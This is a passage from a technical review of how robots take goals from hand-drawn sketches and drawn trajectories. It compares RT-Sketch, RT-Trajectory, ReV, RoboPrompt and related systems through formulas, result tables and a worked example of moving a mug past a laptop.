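| Ambiguous instruction | 8.03 (40%) | 4.45 (13%) | not tested |

Drawings worked about as well as photographs for the ordinary skills, and better when the counter also held five to nine distracting objects. With those objects present, the policy given photographs as goals often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again.

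The ambiguous instructions included "move apple near orange" with several oranges present, and "complete the rainbow". Some of the language policy's errors came from its limited vocabulary. Its training instructions didn't include directions such as "left", so it couldn't reliably follow "move left apple near orange". A current vision-language-action model would probably follow that instruction better, but "complete the rainbow" still doesn't specify which object goes where.

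Sixty-two people also watched videos of the trials and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the robot had done the task described in words and whether it had arranged the objects as shown in the goal. According to a revised version of *RT-Sketch* (2024), the raters didn't know which policy they were watching. With distractors, the drawing policy's scores were 1.5 times as high as the photograph policy's for the task and 1.63 times as high for the arrangement. With ambiguous instructions, its scores were 2.3 and 2.7 times as high as the language policy's. These differences were statistically significant, though each comparison rests on only 15 trials per policy.

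The person who made the drawings in these tests traced the outlines in a photograph of the finished scene, so the drawings were less rough than "sketch" suggests. A real user wouldn't have that photograph. They could trace the robot's current view instead, but would have to place the objects the robot should move by eye.

A smaller test used freehand drawings, made on a blank canvas next to the photograph. For moving one object near another, the average error rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels. Raters gave freehand drawings about 4 out of 7, compared with nearly 7 for traced ones. Adding colour to the traced drawings did not significantly change the ratings. Tracings by six other people worked about as well as the originals, so the policy could handle different people's drawing styles. It had more trouble with wrong proportions and perspective, which sometimes led it to open the wrong drawer.

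### Why photographs cause retrying

Sundaresan and colleagues suspect that the photograph policy reacts to small pixel differences between the scene and the photograph. If a packet of crisps is a few millimetres out of place, or its shadow has moved, the policy picks up the packet again and may knock over something that was already in place. A line drawing has no shadows or textures to match, but the drawing policy occasionally had the same fault. In one trial it kept shifting a packet that was already well placed.

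The pixel scores leave out much of the damage from retrying, because the researchers measured the error in the video frame where the scene came closest to the goal. A robot could reach the right arrangement, wreck it and still score well. The retrying figures are therefore at least as important as the pixel errors.

In the distractor test, the researchers reused goals from earlier trials and added the extra objects afterwards, so the photographs, like the sketches, probably didn't show those objects. If so, a photograph shows bare counter where a distractor now stands, and the robot can match it only by clearing the distractor away, whereas a line drawing just leaves that part of the counter blank.

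### Left out on purpose or by mistake

The researchers explicitly assume that the user draws every object that matters clearly enough to recognise, adds nothing that isn't in the scene, and leaves out only irrelevant details. Under those assumptions, a pen missing from the drawing is useful information, since it means the pen can go anywhere.

But a user who forgets the vase produces the same drawing as one who doesn't care about it, so the robot can't distinguish the two cases from the drawing alone. This policy also has no rule for protecting objects that the user didn't draw. People may be especially likely to leave out a vase because they tend to think about what should change.

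How much a robot should read into an omission depends on the object. Let $p$ be the probability that an object matters, before the robot looks at the drawing. Let $f$ be the probability that the user leaves out an object that matters, and $u$ the probability that they leave out one that doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{left out}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1 - p)\,u} .$$

Suppose $f$ is 10% and $u$ is 80%. If a pen has a 50% chance of mattering before the user draws the scene, leaving it out lowers that chance to 11%. For a vase, $p$ might be 95%, and leaving it out lowers the chance only to 70%. The robot should therefore conclude that the pen probably doesn't matter, but keep protecting the vase.

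RT-Sketch doesn't make this calculation, and it wasn't trained to treat missing objects as irrelevant. The network that made the training drawings received only photographs, so it had no information about which objects had mattered in each recording. The policy's tolerance of distractors seems to be a side effect of training on sparse images.

*WorldSketch* (2026) describes a safer way to leave objects out of a sketch, although its "sketch" is a small 3D model that a VLM builds, not a user's drawing. To open a kitchen door, the VLM models only the door, its handle, its hinge and the target angle. The rest of the kitchen stays in the robot's map as unlabelled voxels (small cubes of occupied space), and a planner finds a path around them. With a similar map, a robot could avoid hitting a forgotten vase without knowing what it was, provided the camera had seen it. The robot would also avoid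 hitting the pen, so it would still need permission to move a pen that lay on the coaster.

In some drawings, the missing parts are necessary. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stack It Up!*, had a robot build block structures from a hand-drawn front view, which can't show the supports at the back. Their system treats the drawing as a source of relations instead of measurements:

1. It fits a box around each drawn block, whose type the user has labelled.
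2. It extracts relations such as left-of, and patterns such as two pillars with a block across them.
3. Generative models propose 3D positions that satisfy those relations.
4. A simulator checks whether the structure stands. If it doesn't, the system adds hidden blocks and tries again.

Across 15 drawings that needed hidden supports, 94.5% of the blocks stayed in place in simulation, compared with 69.8% when the system couldn't add supports. The finished structures satisfied 79.9% of the relations in the drawings. This score favours the system, which uses the same relations to generate the blocks' positions. Still, discarding the drawn distances makes sense when a drawing is wobbly, because "this block is left of that one" is more reliable than the gap between them.

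### The can that stayed on its side

In the test with cans and bottles, the robot had to take an object lying on its side and stand it upright at a particular spot. The drawing and photograph policies usually moved the object to the right spot but left it on its side. The language policy usually stood the object up, but in the wrong place.

The centre of a can is in nearly the same place in the image whether the can is standing or lying down, so the two policies that failed the task had lower pixel errors than the one that succeeded. The human raters caught the failure because they answered a separate question about the task. A mug lying on its side on the coaster could count as a success if pixel error were the only measure.

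The revised version of *RT-Sketch* suggests that an imperfect drawing may not make the orientation clear. That can't be the full explanation, because the photograph policy failed too, and the photographs showed the orientation clearly. Both policies could knock cans over when the goal showed one on its side, so they didn't ignore orientation completely. In a later demonstration on the *RT-Sketch* website, a policy given both the drawing and the words "place the pepsi can upright" got the position and the orientation right.

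The drawing policy also sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place, such as putting an orange where the drawing showed something else. A loose outline can fit several objects, which helps when any fruit will do but causes errors when the user wants a specific one.

### What has followed

The same website reports tests with a different robot arm and policy design. After 60 demonstrations, the arm set a table to match the drawn goal in 10 of 15 trials. The goals took less than 15 minutes to draw. The failures included missed grasps, which a better drawing wouldn't fix.

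Later work has used drawings for narrower purposes. *Interleave-VLA* (2025) describes a policy that accepts written instructions in which a hand-drawn picture identifies the object to act on, although its training data contained no drawings. In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), people used a stylus to draw formations they chose, and a team of small robots formed them. A formation is a simpler goal than a tidy desk because only the overall shape matters.

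### Turning a drawing into a goal image

A user could also have an image generator turn the drawing into a picture for an ordinary goal-image policy, which would avoid training a separate policy for drawings. Sundaresan and colleagues rejected this approach in 2024 because generators could invent objects and their pictures were unlikely to look like the robot's camera images.

Improved generators can still produce convincing images that make bad goals. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* tested this with images generated from written instructions. In simulation, a fixed policy completed 63.3% of single-step tasks with goal images from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 73.1% with images from the paper's own, much smaller model. With real images of the finished scene, it completed 73.6%. On chains of five steps, success was 4.4% with Gemini's images and 30.9% with the smaller model's. On a second benchmark,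 Gemini's images led to more success, at 12.5% compared with 8.3%. Success depended mostly on whether the image showed the right object in the right place, and hardly at all on photorealism.

The smaller model first marks where the object is now, then predicts a mask for where it should end up, and then generates the image. Without the second mask, single-step success fell from 73.1% to 60.1%. A user's rough outline of a mug on a coaster contains much the same information as that mask, so drawings should fit this method well.

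A generator would still have to interpret the user's marks. *ScribbleEdit* (2026), a benchmark for editing pictures with scribbles alone, reports that recent models can't distinguish between lines that mean "move", "resize" and "remove". A cross through the pen could therefore remove it from the goal image, when the user only meant that its position didn't matter. *GIFT* (2026) also uses a fine-tuned image editor to make goals for a policy, but works from written instructions. None of these papers measures how often a robot succeeds when its goal image is generated from a user's drawing.

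Users could also skip the drawing and edit the robot's camera image. In *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), they drag objects to new places, and software fills in the background behind them. Ten people used the system to give instructions for four tasks in simulated kitchens, and took 64.8% less time than with text. Dragging requires no drawing skill and keeps the proportions that freehand drawings get wrong. A flat picture can still be ambiguous. An orange dragged onto a bowl could be in it or in front of it, so the system adds a caption that the user can correct.

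Like any other goal image, the edited picture also shows the pen in a particular place. But the software records which objects the user moved, so a robot could receive that list along with the picture. The list would distinguish the mug from everything else on the desk, though the user would still have to specify that the vase must stay where it is and that the pen can move.

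## How does a drawn trajectory tell a robot the way to do something?

A trajectory sketch shows the route, which a scene sketch leaves out. For the mug task, the user could draw a line that starts at the mug, curves round the laptop and ends at the coaster. The user doesn't have to draw the pen, the vase or the mug's handle.

Much of the later work refers to RT-Trajectory, which Gu and colleagues built in 2023. Its policy takes no written instruction, so the drawing has to convey the whole task.

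### Turning recordings into drawings

The training data were about 73,000 recordings of people steering a real robot through 542 kitchen tasks. Nobody had drawn lines for them, so the researchers used hindsight labelling, with a program that drew each line from what the gripper had done:

1. It reads the 3D position of the gripper's centre at every time step.
2. It projects each position into the image from the robot's head camera, using the camera's known position and lens properties.
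3. It joins the resulting points with straight lines on a blank image.
4. It colours the line, using red for time and green for height.
5. It draws a green circle where the gripper closes on an object and a blue one where it lets go.

The two colour values are

$$\text{red} = \frac{t+1}{T}, \qquad \text{green} = \frac{h_{t+1} - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}} ,$$

where $t$ is the time step, $T$ is the number of steps in the recording, and $h$ is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base. Halfway through a recording, red is about 0.5. If the height scale runs from 0 to 50 cm, a gripper at 20 cm gets a green value of 0.4.

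Red shows which way to move along the line and which parts take longest. It doesn't show how long the whole movement takes, because the red value runs from nearly 0 to 1 whether the movement takes 5 seconds or 20.

The program places the circles by comparing the gripper's commanded position with its measured one. If the fingers haven't closed as far as commanded, an object is probably between them.

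The policy receives the six latest camera images, each with the drawing added as extra colour channels, so each pixel of the line aligns with the part of the scene it crosses. This works only if the camera and the robot's base stay still, which the researchers assume.

To give the robot a new task, the user drags a mouse across the camera image and clicks where the gripper should close or open. The user can also type heights for a few points, and the software fills in the heights between them.

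### Results on seven unfamiliar skills

Gu and colleagues tested the policy on seven skills that weren't in the training data. They compared it with a policy that took goal images and with two that took written instructions, RT-1 and RT-2. All four policies learned from the same robot recordings, and RT-2 also learned from questions and answers about images from the internet.

| Skill | Scenes | Drawing with height | Drawing without height | Goal image | RT-1 | RT-2 |
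|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a container | 12 | 75% | 75% | 8% | 0% | 33% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 6 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 6 | 100% | 67% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Restock a drawer | 12 | 67% | 92% | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 8 | 38% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swivel an office chair | 10 | 70% | 0% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
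| Overall | | 67% | 50% | 26% | 17% | 11% |

The paper reports 64 trials for each policy, but the trials in the scenes it lists add up to 58. Some of the percentages come from very few trials, such as the 75% on the towel, which is three successes out of four.

The language policies had often learned the movements needed for a new task, but not the instructions that described it. For example, folding a towel takes roughly the same arm movement as picking something up and putting it down elsewhere. The lines drawn for these two tasks look alike even though the instructions have little in common, so a policy that follows lines can reuse what it has learned.

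The policy wasn't just replaying its training data, though. The researchers compared its paths with the most similar recorded ones using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers as each follows one of the paths from start to finish. For many of the new skills, even the closest recorded paths were much further away than for a familiar skill. Some recorded paths also looked similar in the image but were at the wrong height.

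Height helped on only some of the skills. Going by the listed scenes, the policy with height succeeded in ten more trials than the one without, three in picking from a chair and seven in swivelling a chair. On the other five skills combined, each version succeeded in 29 of 40 trials, because gains on two skills cancelled out a loss on restocking drawers. Height probably helped more with chairs because most of the training took place at counters and drawers, where the policy could guess the height from the scene, and it had no such experience with chairs.

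### Rehearsed drawings

For each scene in these tests, the researchers tried different drawings on a separate policy and kept the first one that worked, or the last one if none worked within a set number of tries. They then gave that drawing to policies trained from different random starts. The 67% is therefore a result for drawings selected this way, and a newcomer's first drawing would probably do worse.

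Each goal image was the last frame of the rehearsal that had supplied the drawing, so the two usually described the same successful result. But if every rehearsal had failed, the goal image showed a failure, and a policy that matched it perfectly would have failed too. The drawing from that rehearsal could still lead to success, and Gu and colleagues report that it sometimes did. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to goal images. It may also be unfair to RT-1 and RT-2, which were given plain instructions such as "push the chair", apparently without a similar search for better wording.

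Rehearsal can also change what a line means. When the robot had to put an apple on a raised platform, it did better with a line that rose well above the platform and then came down. A user who learns this draws whatever line works, which may not be the route they have in mind. That is harmless with an apple, but an exaggerated line for the mug might cross the laptop.

### One pixel, many depths

A line on a flat image leaves out how far away each point is. If a point is a distance $X$ to the side of the camera's axis and a depth $Z$ in front of the camera, it appears

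$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 0.10 m to the side at a depth of 1.0 m and one 0.12 m to the side at a depth of 1.2 m land in the same place:

$$600 \times \frac{0.10}{1.0} = 600 \times \frac{0.12}{1.2} = 60 .$$

Suppose the camera is 90 cm above the desk, and the user draws a line through a spot on the desk 1.2 m away, behind the laptop. The line of sight to that spot passes 30 cm above the desk at a distance of 0.8 m. If the laptop stands there, the drawing fits both a route behind the laptop and a route over it.

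Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of confusion with their robot. Given the same drawn line, the policy with height information lifted an object, while the policy without it pushed the object further away. Adding height resolves this when the camera looks down at the scene, because every point along a line of sight then has a different height. But the user has to estimate that height from a flat picture.

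### Recovering the third dimension

Another solution, used in *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), is for the user to draw the route on two photographs taken from different angles, ideally at right angles to each other. From the side, the two points in the example above would be about 120 pixels apart. A network turns the two drawings into a smooth 3D curve. It learned this from recordings of the arm moving about, each paired with its projections into the two views.

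This system uses the drawings to create training data, not to set a goal for a single run. The arm follows the 3D curves while the system records what happens, and a policy learns to imitate those recordings. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a smaller one for staying close to the drawn paths. In simulation, it reached about 96% of the performance of a system that started from high-quality demonstrations. It did about 170% better than reinforcement learning with no demonstrations.

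Yu and colleagues also tested three tasks on a real arm:

| Task | Imitation of drawn paths only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 80% | 80% |
| Press a toaster's lever | 60% | about 90% |
| Pick up toast and place it | 36% | about 80% |

The drawings don't show when to close the gripper, which is probably why imitation alone did worst on the toast. The robot could learn what was missing through reinforcement learning, but this needed up to 30,000 interactions and an automatic test of success, which becomes part of the goal specification. If the test checks only that the mug is on the coaster, then only the small reward for staying near the drawn path discourages a shortcut over the laptop.

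With a depth camera, one drawing can be enough. In *SketchPlan* (Norelius, Feldman and Schwager, 2026), the user draws on a depth image from a drone's forward-facing camera, and the system produces a 3D flight path. The depth image alone doesn't determine the path, because it gives the distance to the nearest surface, while the drone flies through the air in front of that surface. A diffusion model trained on about 32,000 simulated flights therefore proposes a plausible path.

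Human drawings caused a further problem. If a drone flies straight ahead, its true path projects to almost a dot in its own camera image, but a person will draw a vertical line. Norelius and colleagues drew lines for 872 of the simulated flights and trained a small model to convert such drawings into true projections. In a simulated building that wasn't in the training data, 10.7% of the resulting paths hit something, compared with 27.8% without the conversion.

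In real flights, the drone came within 1 m of its goal in all five trials on a simple course, all five on a moderately cluttered one, and two of five on a dense one with a ladder and a gate. Before each flight, the user noted which side of the obstacles the drone should pass on and whether it should climb or descend. In the 12 successful runs, the drone passed on the intended side 11 times and changed height as intended 10 times.

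Those notes are valuable because the other tests mostly measure whether the robot finished the job, not whether it went the way the user wanted. But the notes cover only successful runs, and the researchers made all the training drawings themselves. The system also handles sharp turns poorly, which are rare in its simulated flights. One drawing of a nearly 90° turn produced a much gentler curve.

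*L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) combines drawings with a few physical demonstrations. The method places the camera where a flat image loses the least information about the arm's movement. Users then draw on images in which software has moved the objects, so they don't have to rearrange the real scene. If the trained robot makes mistakes, the user corrects it by guiding the arm by hand. In a user study, people made about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations.

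### Lines that a model draws

Many recent systems don't ask the user for a line at all. The user gives a written instruction, and a model draws the route.

Gu and colleagues had a language model write code for a series of gripper positions, based on a text description of the objects. A program then drew those positions as a line on the camera image. The policy that used height information succeeded in 89% of trials at picking up objects and 60% at opening drawers. A simple controller that moved the gripper exactly through the computed positions did worse at picking up objects (83%) but better at opening drawers (71%). Unlike the controller, the policy could adapt to details such as which way an object lay. Both skills were in the training data, so this test doesn't show that a language model can produce good lines for new skills.

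*GT-VLA* (Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath, 2026) splits the work between three models. A vision-language model breaks the instruction into skills, such as picking up or placing, and chooses one target point in the image for each skill. A second model draws a line from the gripper to the target. The third model turns the line and the camera image into arm movements. The system redraws the line as the arm moves.

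On simulated tasks that weren't in the training data, this system succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 15.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model it builds on. When the researchers removed the line and gave the target point directly to the action model, success fell to 30.9%. So the line helped even though it came from a model rather than from someone who knew the right route. Following a visible path is probably easier for the action model than working one out from a single point.

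About 20% of the failures occurred because a 2D line is ambiguous in 3D space, and in simulation 36.5% came from inaccurate lines. Failures to follow the line were much rarer. The lines for picking something up and putting it down also look alike, so the system uses a separate action model for each type of skill. RT-Trajectory instead marks this difference in the drawing, using circles.

Other models also predict a depth for each point. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes a VLM that outputs a route as a list of image positions and depths $(u, v, d)$. Given the depth, the formula above converts pixels to sideways distance, so 60 pixels is 0.10 m at a depth of 1.0 m and 0.12 m at 1.2 m.

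*3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list to guide a policy that works with point clouds, and compares these 3D lines with the flat lines of an earlier system, HAMSTER. With a flat line, the policy has to take each point's depth from the surface behind it, so the line follows the surfaces of the table and objects. In undisturbed simulations, the policy succeeded 53.8% of the time with no line, 49.5% with a flat line and 62.9% with a 3D line. On a real pouring task, where the robot got partial credit for each stage, the scores were 50%, 45% and 68%, in the same order. A flat line can therefore be worse than none if the policy treats the surface depths as the line's real depths.

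The 3D lines still weren't very precise. The model put both the grasp and the placement within 5 cm of the true points in only 41.9% of 148 recorded pick-and-place tasks.

A line drawn by a model shows the model's prediction of how the robot will move, which may not be what the user wants. If the user writes "don't go over the laptop", the VLM in Zhong and colleagues' system still passes on only one target point per skill. The line-drawing model also receives the instruction, but it learned its routes from demonstrations. Unless some of those involved similar warnings, the instruction is unlikely to make it draw a route around the laptop.

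At least the user can see the line and correct it. In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a model that draws its own route, using up to five points, and also accepts a replacement from the user. They told it to pick up a bowl without specifying the clean one or the dirty one, and after it had chosen, they tried to redirect it to the other. It scored 75% when redirected with a drawn line, 33 percentage points more than with a new instruction in the participants' own words. The experiment used one task and 15 trials, and it tested whether a line could change the target, not whether the robot would take a particular route to the same target.

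### What a line leaves out

The line in RT-Trajectory shows where the centre of the gripper goes but not how the gripper turns. *HAMSTER* (2025) acknowledges that its 2D paths can't convey rotation or force. This is a serious omission for a full mug, because the robot could follow the line perfectly and still spill coffee along the whole route. A policy may have learned to keep objects upright, but it wouldn't need to learn this from demonstrations with closed cans, which don't spill. Mehta and colleagues let users mark points where the gripper should rotate, which would help with pouring, but a full mug has to stay level along the whole path.

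A drawn trajectory doesn't show how much force to use. The same line and circles could describe picking up a china mug or a paper cup, so the robot has to use the camera image, or what it has learned, to judge how hard to squeeze.

RT-Trajectory's red channel can show that one part of the route should take longer than another, but it can't set a speed limit such as 20 cm per second, because the colours show only each step's share of the total time. Even a mug held level can spill if the robot starts or stops abruptly.

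A line drawn for the gripper doesn't fully specify where the rest of the arm or a held object will go. Gu and colleagues used a robot arm with seven joints, but a gripper's position and orientation take only six numbers. Even if the user specified both at every moment, the elbow could usually still move, and it might knock over the vase while the gripper stayed on the line. The line also has no width. If a mug 8 cm across passes the laptop with its centre 3 cm from the edge, 1 cm of the mug is over the laptop, although the line itself stays clear.

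**The reason for a detour.** A line that bends round the laptop doesn't show why it bends. The user may want to protect the laptop, may have been avoiding a cable that is no longer there, or may just have an unsteady hand. The robot would need to know the reason to adapt the route sensibly when something changes. If somebody moves the laptop away, the detour is unnecessary. If they slide it under the drawn route, a robot that follows the line will carry the coffee over it.

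## Does the robot treat a drawn path as an order or as a suggestion?

RT-Trajectory treats the line mostly as a suggestion. One limitation Gu and colleagues list is that the policy follows the drawing as well as it can, but the user can't mark a stretch the robot must follow strictly, for example to avoid something fragile. In the mug job, that stretch is the detour round the laptop. One later system, ReV, can make the gripper pass through a chosen point, and others let designers adjust how strongly the drawing influences the robot.

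### Why the policy only does its best

RT-Trajectory learned by copying recorded actions, and its training never measured the distance between the gripper and the drawn path. The policy learns to use the path only as far as it helps predict the operator's next action, and the scene often provides much of the same information. If the gripper is just above a can, the next action is probably to close on it, whatever the path looks like.

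The line also matches the actions in every training example, because a program drew it from the recording. All the recordings were successful too, so the policy had no examples of what to do when a line misses the can by 3 cm or makes a detour for no visible reason.

In GT-VLA, Zhong and colleagues trained the policy to use a drawn line without depending on it entirely. In some training examples, they hid the scene and showed only the line, so that the policy had to use it. In others, they removed the line, so that the policy could still act sensibly when a line was misleading. They also bent some lines slightly. Leaving out any one of these three measures lowered success on unfamiliar simulated tasks from 43.8% to between 30.6% and 33.3%.

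Only 0.6% to 8.3% of GT-VLA's failures came from not following the line. But runs in which the robot ignored the line and still finished the job counted as successes, so these figures leave them out.

### When it helps to stray from the line

Gu and colleagues repeated their comparison of RT-Trajectory with a controller that follows a path exactly, this time using paths from videos of people's hands. These paths were more squiggly than those in the training data. The exact controller picked up the object in 42% of trials, while RT-Trajectory succeeded in 94% without height information and 100% with it. On folding a towel, for which there were only four videos, the exact controller succeeded in 25% of trials and both versions of RT-Trajectory in 75%. If a path is 2 cm off, an exact controller may miss the object, whereas RT-Trajectory can use the camera to correct the error.

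In one run, the robot failed to open a drawer by its handle. It then grasped the drawer's edge and pulled it open, although the drawn line led to the handle.

It is useful for the robot to follow a drawn line loosely near a can or a handle, but the user wants it to follow the line strictly beside a laptop, so one level of strictness can't suit the whole line.

### Measuring how closely the robot follows

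A success rate doesn't show whether the robot took the drawn route. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes a system for giving robots household jobs through sketches, counts completed tasks separately from tasks completed along the drawn path. The robot may stray up to 5 cm to either side of the path when wiping a table and 25 cm when mopping a floor.

The Fréchet distance, the "shortest leash" between two paths, measures the deviation itself. For two lists of points $p_i$ and $q_j$, it is

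$$F = \min_{\text{pairings}}\ \max_{(i,j)}\ \lVert p_i - q_j \rVert ,$$

where a pairing has to include every point and may never go backwards along either path. The formula finds the largest gap in each pairing and then takes the pairing in which that gap is smallest.

Suppose the mug starts at $(0, 0)$ and the coaster is at $(60, 0)$, in centimetres. The laptop lies between them, from 15 to 45 across, and its far edge is at a height of 20 on the plan. The user draws a line through these points:

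$$(0,0),\ (10,30),\ (50,30),\ (60,0).$$

The robot cuts the detour short and goes through $(0,0)$, $(10,12)$, $(50,12)$ and $(60,0)$, which takes the mug over the laptop. The gaps between matching points are 0, 18, 18 and 0 cm, and no other pairing has a smaller maximum, so the Fréchet distance is 18 cm. The distance would also be 18 cm if the robot had swung too wide, through $(10,48)$ and $(50,48)$, even though the mug would have stayed well clear of the laptop, because the Fréchet distance measures the size of the largest deviation and doesn't account for danger.

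The Fréchet distance takes order into account, so a robot that followed the line perfectly but backwards would have a distance of 60 cm. *VFlash* (2026), a paper on predicting paths quickly, also reports the Hausdorff distance, which ignores order and would be zero for the backwards route. Neither measure depends on speed. The version of the Fréchet distance that Gu and colleagues use also ignores the gripper's rotation. They compared the robot's paths only with recorded ones, so their results don't show how closely the robot followed the drawings it was given.

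A simpler measure is the pass rate, the share of runs in which the robot comes within a set distance of a required point. It suits a user who cares about one part of the route, but it doesn't measure the rest of the route.

The third measure is agreement in direction. If the user indicates a movement $u$ and the robot makes a movement $v$, the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} .$$

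The direction score is 1 when the directions match, even if the user asked for 20 cm to the left and the robot moved only 5 cm. *LA4VLA* (2026) uses direction to test spoken-style commands such as "transport the object horizontally to the left". The researchers keep the command fixed, swap the camera image for one that conflicts with it, and check whether the predicted movement still goes left.

### A point the robot has to pass through

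Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Referring-Aware Visuomotor Policy Learning for Closed-Loop Manipulation*, present ReV, which takes a required 3D point from a person or a planning model. ReV generates movements by diffusion and builds the required point into the removal of the noise:

1. A classifier predicts when in the task the gripper should reach the point.
2. A first diffusion model generates a few widely spaced gripper poses, called anchors, that cover the whole task. At each denoising step, the system overwrites the position of the chosen anchor with the required point.
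3. A second diffusion model fills in the movements between neighbouring anchors, whose values it also keeps fixed.
4. The robot moves to the next anchor, takes a new image and repeats the process.

The overwriting in step 2 follows the formula

$$z \leftarrow M \odot A_{\text{known}} + (1 - M) \odot z ,$$

where $z$ is the noisy plan, $A_{\text{known}}$ holds the required values, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask $M$ is 1 for entries that must not change and 0 elsewhere. The other anchors can adjust to the required point, but the point can't move to suit them. ReV fixes only the gripper's position there and leaves its rotation to the policy.

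Ma and colleagues prepared the policy for unusual points by shifting random actions in the training demonstrations and smoothly bending the surrounding path to fit.

The ReV tests used four simulated tasks, with a 5 cm tolerance for passing through the point. A run succeeded only if the robot both passed through the point and finished the task. The table compares ReV with two other diffusion methods. CDP received the point as an extra input, and MPD used a cost function that pulled its path towards the point.

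| Task | ReV: passed / succeeded | CDP: passed / succeeded | MPD: passed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up meat | 100% / 91% | 14% / 14% | 20% / 3% |
| Lift a barrier | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% | 39% / 39% |
| Place food | 100% / 50% | 47% / 33% | 3% / 3% |
| Align a camera | 100% / 92% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |

CDP's 99% on lifting a barrier is an odd exception. The points there may have been close to the route the policy would have taken anyway, and if so, passing through them is weak evidence that it used the input. Measuring the pass rate without giving the policy the point would settle this.

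Requiring ReV to pass through the point lowered its success rate only slightly in simulation. Without a required point, it succeeded in 94%, 99%, 57% and 94% of runs on the same four tasks.

On real robot arms, ReV passed through the required point in all 150 trials across five tasks but succeeded in only 86. Success ranged from 21 of 30 trials at pushing a T-shaped block to 12 of 30 at handing over an eraser. An ordinary diffusion policy passed through the point in 36 of the 150 trials and succeeded in 20. The paper doesn't give real-world results without a required point, so it isn't clear how many of ReV's failures the detour caused.

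The guarantee only holds for points the arm can reach. The robot never reached points under the table or 2 m above it. The guarantee can also make the robot do damage. When the researchers put the point inside a pot or a camera, the robot pushed the object aside and reached the point every time. If a user carelessly put a required point inside the vase, ReV would probably knock the vase over.

ReV also takes points instead of a line, and the policy chooses the route between them. The design allows several points, but Ma and colleagues tested only one per run.

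*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies that output actions one token at a time. The system inserts tokens derived from the user's input, which act as an order, and the policy freely completes the rest of the sequence.

### A drawing whose influence fades

*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user draw a line, mark a point or give a rough direction while the robot is working. A small model turns this input into a draft of the robot's next movements. The system then adds noise to the draft, and the robot's ordinary policy removes the noise. With more noise, the final movements follow the draft less and depend more on the policy.

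The ratio $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise. In the basic version, the policy starts from

$$z = (1 - \gamma)\,a_{\text{draft}} + \gamma\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. At $\gamma = 0$ the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and at $\gamma = 1$ it does what the policy would have done without the user. The policy plans in action chunks, short sequences of movements, and $\gamma$ rises with each new chunk after the user draws. If it starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 each time, the schedule is:

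| Action chunk after the drawing | $\gamma$ | Weight of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 and later | 1.0 | 0 |

The drawing has no influence from the fifth chunk on. If each chunk lasted one second and the trip round the laptop took eight seconds, the policy alone would determine the second half of the route. The robot might turn towards the coaster too early and carry the mug over the laptop's far corner.

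The weights in the table aren't exact shares of control, because even a few denoising steps can change an action a lot. Zou and colleagues therefore developed a refined version that runs the policy's denoising backwards from the draft to find noise that would lead back to the draft, then uses it to replace part of the random noise. This makes the shift from the draft to the policy smoother and closer to linear.

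In the main test, a robot had to put bread in a pot or in the left or right slot of a toaster. The training demonstrations used the same written instruction for all three targets, so the instruction couldn't identify the target. Steering raised average task progress across the targets from 59.6% to 79.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$, from 46.5% to 64.7% for Diffusion Policy, and from 46.2% to 57.3% for FastWAM.

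The robot followed the user's input in 99.4%, 97.1% and 100% of interventions with the three policies. This "prompt alignment" score measures only direction, and only along the dimensions the user specified. If the user draws a line 10 cm to the left of the laptop and the robot moves left but stops 2 cm short of clearing it, the intervention still counts as aligned.

People intervened between 2.4 and 4.8 times per run on average, so these results describe a robot under supervision. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users got about as far with the bread as experienced users, though they had to intervene more often. Fading suits this setting because the user can correct the robot and then let the policy handle the details, but it is less suitable for a user who draws the whole route and then leaves the robot unsupervised.

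*Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) uses another adjustable mixture. It adds noise to a path from a human demonstration and blends the result with the policy's own noisy plan, weighting the human path by $w$ and the plan by $1 - w$.

### Pulling the robot towards a path

A designer can also add a cost for leaving the path. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, do this with guidance fields, which attract the robot to some places and repel it from others. At each denoising step, the system estimates where the planned actions would take the arm, calculates the cost $\mathcal{L}$, and nudges the plan in the direction that lowers it:

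$$A \leftarrow A + \delta\left(v - \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(\nabla \mathcal{L}, \alpha)\right) .$$

Here $A$ is the noisy plan, $v$ is the change the policy would make by itself, $\delta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. Clipping limits the size of the nudge, no matter how far the robot is from the path. VG-Steer, by Bucker and colleagues, uses the same kind of nudge to control distances between objects.

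To follow a path, OmniGuide matches points $x_i$ on the planned route with points $h_i$ on the desired one, always in order, and adds up the squared distances:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i \lVert x_i - h_i \rVert^2 ,$$

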